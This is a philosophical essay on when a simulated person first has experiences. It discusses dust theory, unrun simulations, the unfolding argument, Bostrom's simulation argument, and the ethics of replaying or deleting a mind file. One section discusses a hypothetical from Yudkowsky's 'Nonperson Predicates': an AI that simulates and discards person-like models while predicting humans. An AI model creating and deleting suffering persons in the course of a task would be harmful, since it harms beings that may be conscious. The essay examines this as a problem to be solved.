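On this view, structures are never created or destroyed. Alice's life has a first experience in simulated time, just as the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 has a first number, but it has no starting date in our time. Tegmark concludes that a computer could store a universe's whole history without calculating anything, and the inhabitants should feel just as real. If the universe has a simple law and a simple starting state, its description might fit on a memory stick. He finds it absurd that the stick's existence should affect whether the universe it describes is real.

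*The Tao of It and Bit* (2013) raises the decoder problem for whole universes, since "0" could specify any of them in the right language. It adds that specifying that language would require a further language, and so on without end. This is a good objection to the claim that a description on a disk is enough to make a universe real. It is a weaker objection to Tegmark's 2007 argument, in which the disk makes no difference to whether the universe is real.

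A weaker point in Tegmark's argument is the step from "has the same structure as" to "is". He considers the view that the universe is made of stuff that fits a structure perfectly but also has properties the structure leaves out, and he dismisses these properties because they would have no observable effects. Someone who believes in irreducible qualia will reply that the feel of a toothache is such a property, and that we observe it better than anything else. Two years earlier, *On Math, Matter and Mind* (Hut, Alford and Tegmark, 2005) had warned non-physicists to be wary of claims that modern physics favours one account of how math, matter and mind are related.

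### Dust

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) contains another argument that a mind has no date at which it comes into existence. Its character Paul Durham runs a simulated copy of himself out of order. The computer jumps ten seconds ahead and then works out the states in between backwards, while the copy feels time passing normally. Durham concludes that it doesn't matter how the states are arranged in time or space. If so, they could be scattered across the universe like dust, and every observer that anyone could assemble from the dust already exists, whether or not anyone runs a computer.

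*Dust*, a reader's page about the novel, objects that no computer could reach the final state, with all its memories, without first calculating the states that lead to it. In *The Dust Theory*, his answers to readers' questions, Egan agrees that jumping straight to that state is almost certainly impossible, but suggests that the computer could first calculate the ten seconds in some disguised form and then produce the ordinary states in any order. This spoils the demonstration, because the disguised calculation is a forward run, much like an encrypted simulation, and the copy's experience may have occurred during that run rather than in the scrambled states.

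Egan also accepts that the experiments prove nothing. The copy's later memories depend only on its starting state, so it would report ten ordinary seconds whatever had happened.

The obvious objection to the dust theory is that the scattered states don't cause one another. Egan replies that, on the theory, causality is just correlation between states. But even philosophers who explain causation by correlation usually require a regular pattern. On David Hume's account, roughly, a flame causes pain only if similar flames are regularly followed by similar pains. Suppose that one patch of dust stands for Alice touching a flame, and another, a billion light years away, stands for her feeling pain. Countless patches like the first will have no patch like the second in the corresponding place. The correlation comes from whoever picked the patches, as it did with Putnam's rock.

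*Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, a 1996 essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec in the magazine Telepolis, contains ideas that Egan calls essentially identical to the dust theory. Moravec argues that observers inside a simulated world don't need anyone outside to watch them, so it shouldn't matter whether an outsider could find a practical way to interpret the machine. But if any mathematically possible interpretation is allowed, a big enough table can map the passage of time to any simulation. He concludes that every possible world is as real to its inhabitants as ours is to us. However, the table has to contain the whole world, just as an interpretation that gets a person out of a single bit has to contain the person.

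### Simulations nobody runs

The computer scientist John Regehr reached a similar view by thinking about how programmers save time. His *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* begins with Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Life can carry out any computation, so if a program can have a mind, some pattern of Life cells can too.

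The simplest way to run Life is to update every cell at every step. A method called Hashlife is often much faster. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so an 8 × 8 block determines what its central 4 × 4 cells will be two steps later. Hashlife stores that result and looks it up whenever the same block appears again. By combining small blocks into larger ones, it can compute states further ahead without working out every step in between.

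Regehr thinks beings in the grid couldn't notice, because the rules of their world are the same. But if Hashlife can skip some steps, a programmer might skip all of them. Some simulated worlds provably reach a known final state, so the program could replace the first state with the last in a single step. Regehr sees only a difference of degree between skipping some steps and skipping them all, and wonders whether setting up the first state would be enough to make a simulation real.

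Regehr finds another puzzle in Time Warp, a method for sharing a simulation among several processors. Each processor runs ahead without waiting for its neighbours, and if a late message arrives, it goes back and recalculates. A simulated person might therefore suffer the same injury twice, or die and then be alive again. Regehr lists six possible solutions to these puzzles and prefers Tegmark's, in which every mathematically describable world already exists. On this view, a simulation only lets us observe one of those worlds, and nothing the programmer does affects the people inside.

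The step from Hashlife to an unrun simulation is larger than it looks. Egan points out that Hashlife speeds up some patterns more than others, and that patterns carrying out complex computations are unlikely to benefit. A simulation of Alice would seldom repeat a large block exactly, so Hashlife would have to work through most of her life in small steps. But the single jump to the end leaves out every state in which she could have felt anything.

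A commenter on Regehr's essay made a more general objection, that his preferred answer doesn't address the particular case being asked about. If the commenter punches you and asks whether it hurt, replying that the multiverse contains every possible punch that hurts doesn't answer whether this one did. The six-part question is likewise about a particular sheet of paper, computer and brain. If Alice's life exists as mathematics regardless, it exists whether the computer is running, switched off or never built, so we still don't know whether the running computer has any experience of its own.

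### Why the world is orderly

Egan doesn't take the dust theory very seriously because the universe is far more orderly than it needs to be, though he has never heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. If every arrangement of dust that contained observers were real, arrangements that surrounded them with chaos would outnumber those with uniform laws by billions to one. Geoff Smith (2000) had made the same argument in a mailing-list message, *Re: Permutation City*.

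A small calculation shows how strong it is. Suppose that 100 bits are enough to describe what you will see in the next second, though the real number is far higher, and that only one of the 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) possible descriptions fits the laws of physics. If all of them are real and count equally, you should be almost certain that the next second will be chaos, but the room around you stays as it was.

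*Getting Over Dust Theory*, a LessWrong discussion, includes two attempts to answer this. One contributor suggested that lawful simulations might contain a higher density of observers, but nobody gave a reason to expect enough extra observers to make up for the number of chaotic worlds. Another contributor ignores dust minds because nobody could interact with them, which is sensible in practice but doesn't show that they aren't real.

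Tegmark's theory faces a similar difficulty. *And the math will set you free* (2015) argues that a great many mathematical structures can contain simulations of any computer. The theory therefore predicts only that our universe is complex enough to simulate intelligences like us, which tells us little about its laws. Tegmark replies to such criticism that many things people can imagine aren't well-defined structures, and that miracles may be rare wherever the world is regular enough for observers to evolve. But a structure could contain an observer who never evolved, such as a Boltzmann brain, which forms by chance. Tegmark himself rules out certain structures as descriptions of our world because most observers in them would be Boltzmann brains. The same test should apply to the collection of all structures.

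### Weighting worlds and minds

One repair is to give worlds different weights. Tegmark suggests labelling each structure with a string of bits that defines it and giving a string of *n* bits the weight 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Suppose one universe is orderly throughout, and another matches it until tonight, when a particular chaotic scene appears. Defining the second takes all the bits that define the first, plus perhaps 50 to specify when the laws stop and 100 to describe the scene. Its weight is therefore 2<sup>−150</sup> times that of the orderly universe. There are 2<sup>100</sup> possible scenes, so all the chaotic versions together have 2<sup>−50</sup> times the weight of the orderly universe, or about one part in 10<sup>15</sup>. An observer can therefore confidently expect the room to stay as it was.

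Tegmark calls it a major concern that these weights depend on how we translate structures into bits, and he knows of no obvious candidate for the right translation. A translation designed to give chaotic worlds short bit strings would bring the problem back.

We could apply the same idea to minds within one universe by counting the bits needed to find each of them. It takes about 330 bits to pick out one cubic metre and one second from the history of the observable universe, which is enough to locate Alice's computer. If her states were scattered as dust, each would need its own address. At 10,000 steps per simulated second, one second of her life would take more than three million bits, even if each state were stored whole in one place. The scattered Alice would therefore have almost no weight. But the pencil line is as easy to find as the computer, and a short decoder can read it. Weighting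 minds this way therefore discounts dust but gives us no reason to prefer a run to a record.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, considers narrowing the collection of worlds instead. In *Causal Universes* (2012), he imagines a computer that lists every possible history of a 16-cell Game of Life grid over three ticks. Each history takes 48 bits, so there are about 281 trillion. The computer then marks the histories that obey a set of rules allowing a small amount of time travel. On a vastly larger grid, some of the marked histories would describe people who remember travelling in time. Yudkowsky wouldn't expect the list alone to make anyone real, and he doesn't know whether the marking would.

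With ordinary rules, checking a history is close to running it. The computer applies the rule to each listed state and compares the result with the next state on the list. But it then takes that next state from the list, so changing one state wouldn't change the later ones.

Yudkowsky finds it suggestive that our universe seems to allow step-by-step calculation from past to future, because most mathematical structures don't. Perhaps only causal universes like ours can be real, or can contain conscious beings. This would exclude a great deal of mathematics, but it wouldn't be enough to explain order, because a computer could also follow a rule like "Obey the laws of physics until tonight, then produce this chaotic scene" step by step.

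### Reality fluid

In the 2012 thread, a commenter called khafra noticed that "magical reality juice" was close to Yudkowsky's phrase "magical reality fluid". Yudkowsky uses the phrase for whatever makes some worlds or experiences count for more than others, and it reminds him that he is still fundamentally confused about it.

On Tegmark's view, two structures exist in exactly the same way, and nothing in the entities and relations of either could make it count 2<sup>150</sup> times as much as the other. If the weight is a real quantity, it has to come from outside the structures. It would then be an extra ingredient like the commenter's "juice", and one that comes in amounts.

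One way to avoid this is to say that the weights only express how much we care about different worlds. *I Like Simplicity But Not That Much* includes roughly this view, from a contributor who reports caring about universes much as if reality fluid were spread among them. This needs no new ingredient, but it can't explain why the world is orderly, because caring little about chaotic worlds doesn't explain why you aren't in one. Treating the weights as advice about what to expect has a similar weakness, because it doesn't explain why the advice keeps working. To explain the order we see, the weights would have to be something in reality.

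Weighting the structures would also make the theory less simple. Pentashagon's only evidence for Tegmark's view was that a theory that includes every structure is simpler than one that picks out ours. According to Tegmark, the whole collection takes no bits to specify. But to weight the collection, we have to choose how to translate structures into bits, and stating that choice takes some bits.

Someone who believes in just one physical universe doesn't need weights, but they have to accept without explanation that this universe exists and other consistent ones don't. Reducing Suffering's *Why Does Physics Exist* offers some support for taking existence seriously. Even if we are badly confused about what existence is, something like Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" still seems to show that there is something rather than nothing. If that is an extra fact, it is a fact about the universe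 as a whole. Alice doesn't need another such fact when the computer starts, just as a storm doesn't need one when the wind rises.

### A recording and a timeless universe

Many physicists and philosophers think that past, present and future events are all equally real. Tegmark compares history on this view to a whole videotape rather than a single frame. To an observer inside spacetime, a particle seems to move, but on this view it is a motionless strand in four dimensions, and a person is a thick, very tangled bundle of strands.

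If our own lives are like this, it may seem unfair to complain that the pencil line doesn't move. *Timeless Causality* is an essay about keeping cause and effect in a universe without flowing time. One reader objected that if the universe is timeless, a detailed model of one, stored in a computer's memory or written in symbols on paper, would have conscious beings living in it.

A timeless universe still has dates in it. A run can have an earliest part at a particular place and time, just as a road can begin at a harbour although nothing happens to the road there. Pentashagon was right that there is no date outside the universe, but the six-part question is only about a date inside it.

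Each domino's fall depends on the one before it, whereas the states in the video recording don't depend on one another. This difference remains in four dimensions, where both the dominoes and the video are motionless. If the fifth tile had been missing, the same laws would have produced a different history from there on, but if one mark on the pencil line had been missing, the marks after it could have been just the same.

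If the line holds the full trajectory, each state along it is followed by the state that Alice's rule would produce. Someone who thinks causality is only correlation might therefore say that each state on the paper causes the next. But this regularity holds on one sheet because someone drew it there, and similar marks on other sheets needn't follow it, whereas the regularities that connect one nerve impulse with the next hold in every brain.

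Tegmark might answer that a complete record could include the dependence too, by storing the rule along with the states. But a record can describe a relation that its own parts don't have. Two dots on a map can be labelled as towns 80 kilometres apart while being three centimetres apart on the paper. Likewise, a line that includes Alice's rule describes how her pain depends on her tooth, but including the rule doesn't make one group of marks depend on another.

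Some accounts of time would widen the gap. In *On the Nature of Time*, Wolfram says the progress of time is the universe's continuing computation of each state from the one before. If he is right, no time passes for Alice along a finished line, however long it is.

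## What the answer would change in observation and conduct

In the discussion under *The "Scary problem of Qualia"*, the commenter who complained of "magical reality juice" suggested dropping the word "existence" and asking what we expect to see. On this test, questions about when the recorded person began are meaningful if and only if their answers constrain what we should see or do, and the commenter thought they did. Another commenter, latanius, first thought the puzzle resembled the question of whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, then decided that it mattered because our moral judgements depend on it.

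This test is too strict as a general test of meaning. Either Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday or he didn't, though nothing we will ever see or do depends on it. But the test is a good way to find out what difference it makes when Alice's first experience occurs.

### What an observer would see

Suppose a functionalist dates Alice's first experience to moment 4, when the computer runs her, and a supporter of integrated information theory (IIT) dates it to moment 6, when the biological brain starts working. Both expect the same words on the computer's screen, including Alice's answers if an engineer asks her when she began. At first she will say that she is forty and remembers her tenth birthday. If the engineer shows her the computer's log, she may decide that she began at nine o'clock this morning. Either observer could predict these answers from her states and the engineer's messages,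 without deciding whether she feels anything.

Waiting for moment 6 doesn't settle whether the simulation felt anything. If the biological brain continues from the simulation's last state, the living Alice will remember having a toothache in the computer, and she will have the same memory whether or not anyone felt it. The functionalist will believe her, while the supporter of IIT will reply that her memory accurately records what happened in the simulation but that nobody felt a toothache.

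A few theories do predict an observable difference. If Penrose is right, or if a nonphysical mind acts on neurons, the computer may fail to talk like Alice, and engineers could discover this. But once the computer reproduces what she says and does, we can't determine from her behaviour which date is correct.

### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, used a general form of this problem to argue against what they call *causal structure theories*, which tie consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another. These include IIT and recurrent processing theory. According to recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and conscious seeing requires later areas to send signals back to earlier ones.

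A network with loops of this kind is *recurrent*, while in a *feedforward* network signals only travel onward. Any recurrent network has feedforward counterparts that produce the same outputs from the same inputs, as accurately as one likes. The unfolded ring of fifteen cells is a small example. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Scientists who study consciousness rely on physical measurements, which they base on what people report.
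2. For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart unless it looks at their internal workings.
4. Scientists can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out which kind does.
5. So if supporters of a causal structure theory accept that the feedforward system may be conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment can support the denial, and the theory is outside science.

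In one of the paper's examples, a surgeon replaces the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals it would have received, so the patient still describes the rain and enjoys it. Doerig and colleagues also explain how to build a system that reports seeing a cat but, according to IIT, is smelling ham.

Unlike a zombie, an unfolded brain differs physically from an ordinary one, so physicalism doesn't rule it out, and a suitable design is mathematically guaranteed to exist. But according to *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, unfolding a human brain for even a few hundred milliseconds might take more than astronomical resources, and unfolded systems tend to stop matching the originals when someone interferes with them. The resource requirement doesn't matter much to an argument about what is possible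 in principle. The mismatch matters more, because an experimenter who stimulates one neuron in a recurrent brain may find that no single part of the unfolded version corresponds to that neuron.

A later version of the argument comes very close to moment 4. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) report in *When philosophical nuance matters* that the argument's defenders replaced the feedforward network with an ordinary computer that simulates a real person's brain and controls a robot. The robot would pass every test of consciousness that the person passes, so the defenders see no reason to call one conscious and the other not.

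### Why evidence from human beings still counts

Usher and colleagues reply that this reasoning would rule out far too much, including functionalist theories. Functionalism is about the steps that lead from inputs to outputs, and different steps can lead to the same outputs. For example, a program could add 7 to every number it receives, subtract 7 again, and then continue as before. A lookup table could reproduce all the answers of a system that broadcasts information to its specialised parts. If matching outputs make a theory about wiring unscientific, then theories about algorithms should be unscientific for the same reason.

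The argument's defenders answered that a table would also contain the broadcasting if we define broadcasting by its function. That seems wrong for a table that goes straight from questions to answers, because nothing in it receives a broadcast.

Others have used the same reasoning deliberately against a wider range of theories. *Falsification and consciousness* describes *substitutions*, which replace one system with another that gives the same reports, even though a theory's prediction about consciousness may change. It finds that nearly all contemporary theories are open to this mismatch, because they base their predictions on one kind of data and test them against another. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) replaces a program with the shortest one that computes the same function. If a theory's prediction changes, it no longer fits the reports, but if the prediction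 can never change, it depends only on the reports and the theory is trivial.

So either something is wrong with the test, or hardly any theory of consciousness is scientific. Usher and colleagues think the mistake is to treat a report as evidence regardless of who or what produces it. We believe other people's reports because we know from our own case what it is like to see a bright light, and because three conditions normally hold: we have no reason to suspect a lie, the person's experience can reliably affect what they say, and their brain works much as ours does. The third condition fails for the feedforward robot and may fail for Alice in the computer.

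They recommend testing theories on human beings first. To test whether seeing requires recurrent signals, researchers could disrupt those signals with magnetic pulses, in volunteers or in themselves, and check whether the experience changes. They wouldn't have to assume the theory to interpret the result.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, object that researchers can measure experience only through reports and brain activity. They add that if IIT is true, reports can vary independently of experience, so its supporters can't justify trusting the reports on which they base the theory. This is a serious difficulty for IIT, but it doesn't show that experiments on people are useless. For example, if people went on seeing normally without any recurrent signals, that would undermine both recurrent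 processing theory and any date for Alice's first experience that relied on it.

Observation can therefore affect the answer indirectly, by eliminating theories. It can't settle the question, since two theories might fit every result from human beings and still disagree about the computer.

### The chance that you are simulated

There is one place where the date of a simulated mind's first experience could affect what you yourself should expect to see. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, calculates what fraction of people with experiences like ours live in simulations:

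*f*<sub>sim</sub> = *f*<sub>P</sub> *f*<sub>I</sub> *N* / (*f*<sub>P</sub> *f*<sub>I</sub> *N* + 1)

Here *f*<sub>P</sub> is the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive to develop enormous computing power, *f*<sub>I</sub> is the fraction of those that want to simulate their ancestors, and *N* is the average number of complete simulated histories that each of these produces. If *f*<sub>P</sub> and *f*<sub>I</sub> are both 1 per cent and *N* is a million, the fraction of people like us who are simulated is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. Bostrom thinks *N* would be extremely large. If so, either *f*<sub>P</sub> or *f*<sub>I</sub> is close to zero, or nearly everyone like us is simulated.

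He then argues that your confidence that you are simulated should equal this fraction, unless you have information about which group you are in. He compares this to carrying a harmless stretch of DNA. If, say, 60 per cent of people carry it and you have never been tested, you should be 60 per cent confident that you carry it.

In *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, Birch calls this step bold. *Are You a Sim?* points out that someone with particular information about whether they belong to a group should be guided by that information rather than by the general proportion. Bostrom's exception for people with information is meant to cover such cases, so the dispute is about what counts as information.

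The theories in the puzzle differ on whether running a simulation is enough to produce experience. If experience needs a living brain, your headache shows that you aren't simulated, however many simulations there are. If a run is enough, a simulated person could have the same headache, so yours doesn't rule out that you are simulated. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that a run is enough, and accepts the 99 per cent figure, should therefore be about 50 per cent confident of being simulated.

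This would hardly change what such a person expects to see tomorrow, because a good simulation would look like the ordinary world. Bostrom adds that its operators could edit the memory of anyone who noticed a fault, or rerun the last few seconds.

Suppose a scanner copies your brain tonight while you sleep, and engineers start 99 simulations of you, each in a simulated copy of your bedroom. The curtains are closed in all 100 bedrooms. Behind your real curtains is the street, and behind each simulated pair is a sign that reads "You are in a computer". If you think running a simulation is enough for experience, and that copies have separate experiences, you should be 99 per cent confident on waking that you will see the sign when you open the curtains. If you think experience needs a living brain, you should expect the street.

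Anyone who really saw the sign would know that simulated people can have experiences. But that person couldn't prove it to the engineers, because the simulation would produce the same report of seeing the sign whether or not it felt anything.

Seeing the street is harder to interpret. If you started out 50 per cent confident that running a simulation is enough to produce experience, your confidence should fall to about 1 per cent, because on Bostrom's way of counting you are 100 times more likely to see the street if it isn't enough. This is odd, because everyone knew in advance that the person in the real bedroom would see the street. Some philosophers would avoid this result by saying that waking up should by itself have made you more confident that the simulations have experiences, since that view implies there are more people you could be. The two changes would then cancel out.

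### Computing a mind in order to predict it

For questions of conduct, it is enough to compare four views of when a mind begins: when a complete record of it exists, when any process shows its states in the right order, when the simulation is run, or only when there is a living brain or hardware built like one. Manfred, the commenter who brought up heaps of sand, thought we can't escape these questions by avoiding the disputed word, because we care directly about whether somebody is there.

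The first choice is whether to work out a person's thoughts to predict them, as the drawer at moment 2 might do before touching the paper. Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) raises this as a problem for artificial intelligence. Astronomers predict a planet's position by calculating the movements of a simplified planet moment by moment. To predict a human very accurately, an AI might likewise build a model so detailed that it was a person. Such a model would claim to be conscious for much the same reason the human does. The AI might test trillions of these models as hypotheses about the human, and each of these people would die when the evidence ruled out their hypothesis.

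Anyone who thinks a run is enough for experience should refuse to predict Alice's worst day by running it, even if nobody reads the result. So should anyone who thinks a replay or a record is enough, because the computer goes through the same states and stores them in its memory. Someone who thinks experience needs a living brain can be indifferent to the run. A functionalist can also be indifferent to some shortcuts, such as guessing Alice's bedtime from the average of her last seven.

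Yudkowsky proposed that programmers look for a *nonperson predicate*, a test that an AI could apply to a model before running it. The test must return 1 for every person and may return either 1 or 0 for anything else. Any model that gets a 0 is therefore not a person, but some models that get a 1 may not be people either.

The test is allowed to return 1 for a harmless model, since the AI then loses a useful way of making predictions and has to find another. It must never return 0 for a person, because the AI might then create somebody, make her suffer and delete her. A test that always returned 1 would be safe but useless, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had nothing better to offer.

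He suggested using several tests and approving a model if any of them returned 0. This works only if no test ever returns 0 for a person. If each of ten tests wrongly returned 0 for one person in a hundred, and their mistakes were independent, about 9.6 per cent of people would get a 0 from at least one test. Adding tests would therefore make the procedure more dangerous.

Disagreement about when experience begins also limits which programs a test can approve. A supporter of IIT might write a test that returns 0, meaning no experience, for every program on a conventional computer. If functionalists are right, this test would return 0 for programs that do have experience, which is the mistake it must never make. A cautious test should return 0 only where all the theories we take seriously agree that there is no experience. It would return 0 for a program that averages seven bedtimes, but not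 for a detailed simulation of Alice's neurons.

One reader asked why people had to solve this problem when an advanced AI could do it for them. The reply was that the AI would have to understand consciousness without simulating anyone conscious in the process. Another reader pointed out that the AI needn't forget a hypothesis that failed the test and could keep reasoning about it abstractly, as long as it didn't run the model.

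A third reader worried about novelists, whom writing guides encourage to be cruel to their characters. Unlike the computer, a novelist has a living brain, so nobody can dismiss this worry by objecting to the hardware. The better answer is that a novelist imagines very little of what goes on in a character's head. When the heroine breaks her leg, the novelist may wince, but doesn't work out what billions of the heroine's neurons are doing.

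### Storing and replaying a day of suffering

Suppose an operator has a file that describes every state Alice would go through on a day of constant pain. Only someone who thinks a record is enough for experience has to object to the file itself. Everyone else can object to what people might do with it, since a cruel owner could start a simulation from its first state.

Replaying the file on a computer is wrong if going through the right states in the right order is enough for pain. Someone who thinks a record is enough for pain should also object if loading the file makes another copy of the suffering. People who think pain requires a run or a living brain can be indifferent to the replay.

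The operator may not be sure which view is correct. Suppose that the operator gives 10 per cent credence to the view that replays are experienced, and plans to replay the day 1,000 times. If each repeat counts separately, the expected amount of suffering is

0.1 × 1,000 × 1 day = 100 days.

If all the repeats together count as one experience, it is

0.1 × 1 day = 0.1 day.

The second figure assumes that nobody has already lived the day. If the file came from an earlier run that somebody experienced, and identical experiences count only once, the replays add nothing.

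| Expected suffering that 1,000 replays add | Nobody has lived the day | Somebody has already lived it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats count separately | 100 days | 100 days |
| Identical experiences count once | 0.1 day | 0 days |

The larger figure matters even to an operator who doubts it. If the operator is only 20 per cent confident that repeats count separately, the expected total for a day nobody has lived is still 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.1, or about 20 days.

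None of these totals is a likely result. All the replays depend on the same theory, so if repeats count separately, there is a 90 per cent chance of no suffering and a 10 per cent chance of 1,000 days of it. An operator who particularly wants to avoid disasters has even more reason to cancel the plan.

*The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* also raises the possibility that two identical experiences count as two, but the second adds less value than the first. This is fairly plausible for pleasure, since we might prefer a variety of good lives to the same one repeated. It is much less plausible for pain, because if the thousandth replay hurts, it is hard to see why the previous 999 should make it matter less.

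The calculation measures suffering in simulated days. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* leaves open whether the length of an experience should mean its objective duration or the duration its subject experiences. On a computer that takes an hour to produce one second of Alice's life, a simulated day takes nearly ten years, so the operator's 100 days would take almost a thousand. Simulated time is the more reasonable measure because Alice would have the same thoughts at any speed, and nothing would seem to her to last longer on a slow machine.

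### Pausing, deleting and switching off

Pausing Alice's run matters little on most views. People who think running the simulation is enough to give her experiences can be indifferent to a pause as long as someone restarts the machine, because she loses no simulated time. People who think experience requires a living brain don't think she has any to interrupt.

Someone who thinks a single stored state can have an experience has more reason to worry, because the machine might hold Alice in the same instant of pain for as long as the pause lasts. A believer in records can avoid this worry by saying that her time depends on the length of the file, not on the clock in the room. A year's pause could still matter to Alice for ordinary reasons, since her friends outside would be a year older when she came back.

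The next choice is whether to delete the only record of somebody. If a record is enough for a mind, deletion may destroy a person who exists now. On the other three views, nobody is having experiences in the file, so deletion hurts nobody at the time, though it may still take away a future.

How bad it is to delete a record depends more on who the record describes than on when experience begins. If nobody has ever run Alice, deleting her first state is much like deciding not to have a child. But Ruth died just as a scanner recorded her brain. Someone who thinks she could survive through the record should think deleting it ends her last chance to live, while someone who thinks people are organisms should see only the loss of a detailed document about a dead woman.

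It also matters whether the deleted copy is the only one. If the engineers save Alice's state every night and somebody deletes everything since the last copy, a person who accepts the psychological view of survival can compare her loss to a day of amnesia. If there is no earlier copy, the loss is more like death. But deleting a complete record of a life that has already finished takes away nothing that anyone was going to experience.

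The last choice, from the 2012 discussion, is whether to shut down the computer when a simulated person is about to be tortured.

If experience requires running the simulation, and nobody has run this part of her life before, shutting down the computer prevents the torture. Shutting it down also prevents the torture if a replay is enough for experience, as long as nobody plays the scene elsewhere. If experience requires a living brain, there is no torture to prevent, and the operator can be indifferent to whether the computer is shut down.

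Someone who thinks a record is enough for a mind to exist may have to say that the torture already exists if the file contains the whole trajectory, or even just the first state and the rule, so it is too late to prevent it. Someone who believes that every mathematical structure is real must say that the torture happens whatever the operator does.

That last view seems to remove any reason to shut down the machine, but it would also remove any reason not to torture people in ordinary life. In his 2006 paper on duplicate brains, Bostrom rejects a similar conclusion about an infinite universe for much the same reason.

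How the operator found out about the torture also matters. If the warning came from a list of events that the computer was about to feed into the simulation, the operator still has time to act. But if the operator ran the simulation ahead to see what would happen, and running a simulation is enough to produce experience, the torture already happened during that run.

Shutting down the computer also ends the simulated person's life, or at least interrupts it. The commenter mentioned a gentler option of changing the mathematics slightly to send her a message that saves her some trouble. If a run is enough to produce her experiences, and nobody runs the original version, she never experiences the trouble. If every mathematical structure is real, the version of her who received no message also exists, and the operator hasn't helped that version.

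### Whether every file becomes an emergency

The operator's credence of 10 per cent is substantial, but someone might object that the same reasoning works with absurdly small credences. Suppose you give one chance in a million to the view that a stored record is enough for experience, and there are a billion copies of the file that describes Alice's day of pain. If copies count separately, the expected suffering is 1,000 days, ten times as much as in the operator's plan, so even backing up a hard disk could be a serious moral problem.

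DaFranker raised a version of this in 2012. Yudkowsky had written fiction in which a character thinks about billions of sentient insects. DaFranker asked whether writing this had instantly caused immense suffering, because an AI could one day read the words, decode them and simulate the insects.

The length of the decoder provides a good answer in this example. A sentence about billions of insects contains almost no information about any particular insect. An AI that simulated them would have to supply nearly all the details, so any suffering would come from what the AI did. The same is true of ordinary photographs and spreadsheets. Someone who thinks a complete record of a mind is enough for a mind to exist can still deny that these files are such records.

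When we don't know what a file contains, small credences also give us reasons both to delete it and to keep it. The file might contain someone in pain, but it might equally contain someone who is happy, and deleting it might kill her. Unless we have a reason to think one of these more likely, we have no reason to delete the file rather than keep it.

Neither answer works for a billion copies of a file that we know describes a day of pain. One could ignore any theory with a credence below some limit, such as one in a million. Dividing the copies among a thousand owners wouldn't get around this rule, because it wouldn't make the theory any less likely, whereas similar rules often let people divide a large risk into many small ones and ignore each of them. But the limit would still be arbitrary. An owner whose credence was just below it could ignore a billion copies, while an owner whose credence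 was just above it would have to treat them as a disaster.

Caution can also do harm. *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that if people wrongly treat AI systems as conscious, they may take resources away from humans and animals who can suffer. It also says that wrongly treating a conscious system as unconscious might be worse, partly because, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues, people could copy such systems and run them very fast. Which mistake to avoid depends on what people would have to give up to avoid it. The operator loses nothing by skipping 1,000 pointless replays, so a credence of 10 per cent is more than enough reason to skip them. Searching every hard disk in the world for hidden minds would take a great deal of work, and a credence of one in a million in a view with so little support seems a poor reason to start.

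### When a physicalist and a dualist would act differently

A physicalist and a property dualist who accept with equal confidence that running a suitable program is enough for experience will object to the same predictions and be indifferent to the same files. They should also give the same probability to being simulated, because Bostrom's argument requires only that such a program would in fact be conscious, whether or not this is a necessary truth. The commenter who proposed the test seems to have been right that the problem has little to do with choosing between physics and qualia.

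Some dualists hold further beliefs that could change what they do. A substance dualist, for example, might think that deleting Alice doesn't end her existence because her soul survives. But two people can disagree about that while agreeing on when experience begins.

Borderline cases are different. Suppose the computer stops after 700 steps, and nobody can say whether that was enough for a moment of pain. The dualist thinks there either was a pain or wasn't, and may give each possibility a 50 per cent chance. A physicalist who thinks the case is vague may decide it matters half as much as a definite pain. So far, both would make the same choices.

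Suppose someone offers to sell the answer to the dualist and the physicalist. The dualist has a reason to pay, because the answer could show that the next 700-step run would be harmless, but the physicalist has none, because he thinks the question has no answer.

The same difference could affect how they count copies. Bostrom remarks that a hard-line physicalist might call it a purely verbal question whether two identical brains have one experience or two. He replies that at least part of the question's meaning comes from its consequences for ethics and for what we should believe, since choosing a definition can't make it acceptable to copy a brain in agony. A physicalist can accept this and still say that, in the strangest cases, there is no fact of the matter and people have to decide what to care about. A dualist who thinks every experience is a basic feature of the world will say that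 people might decide wrongly and hurt someone without ever finding out.
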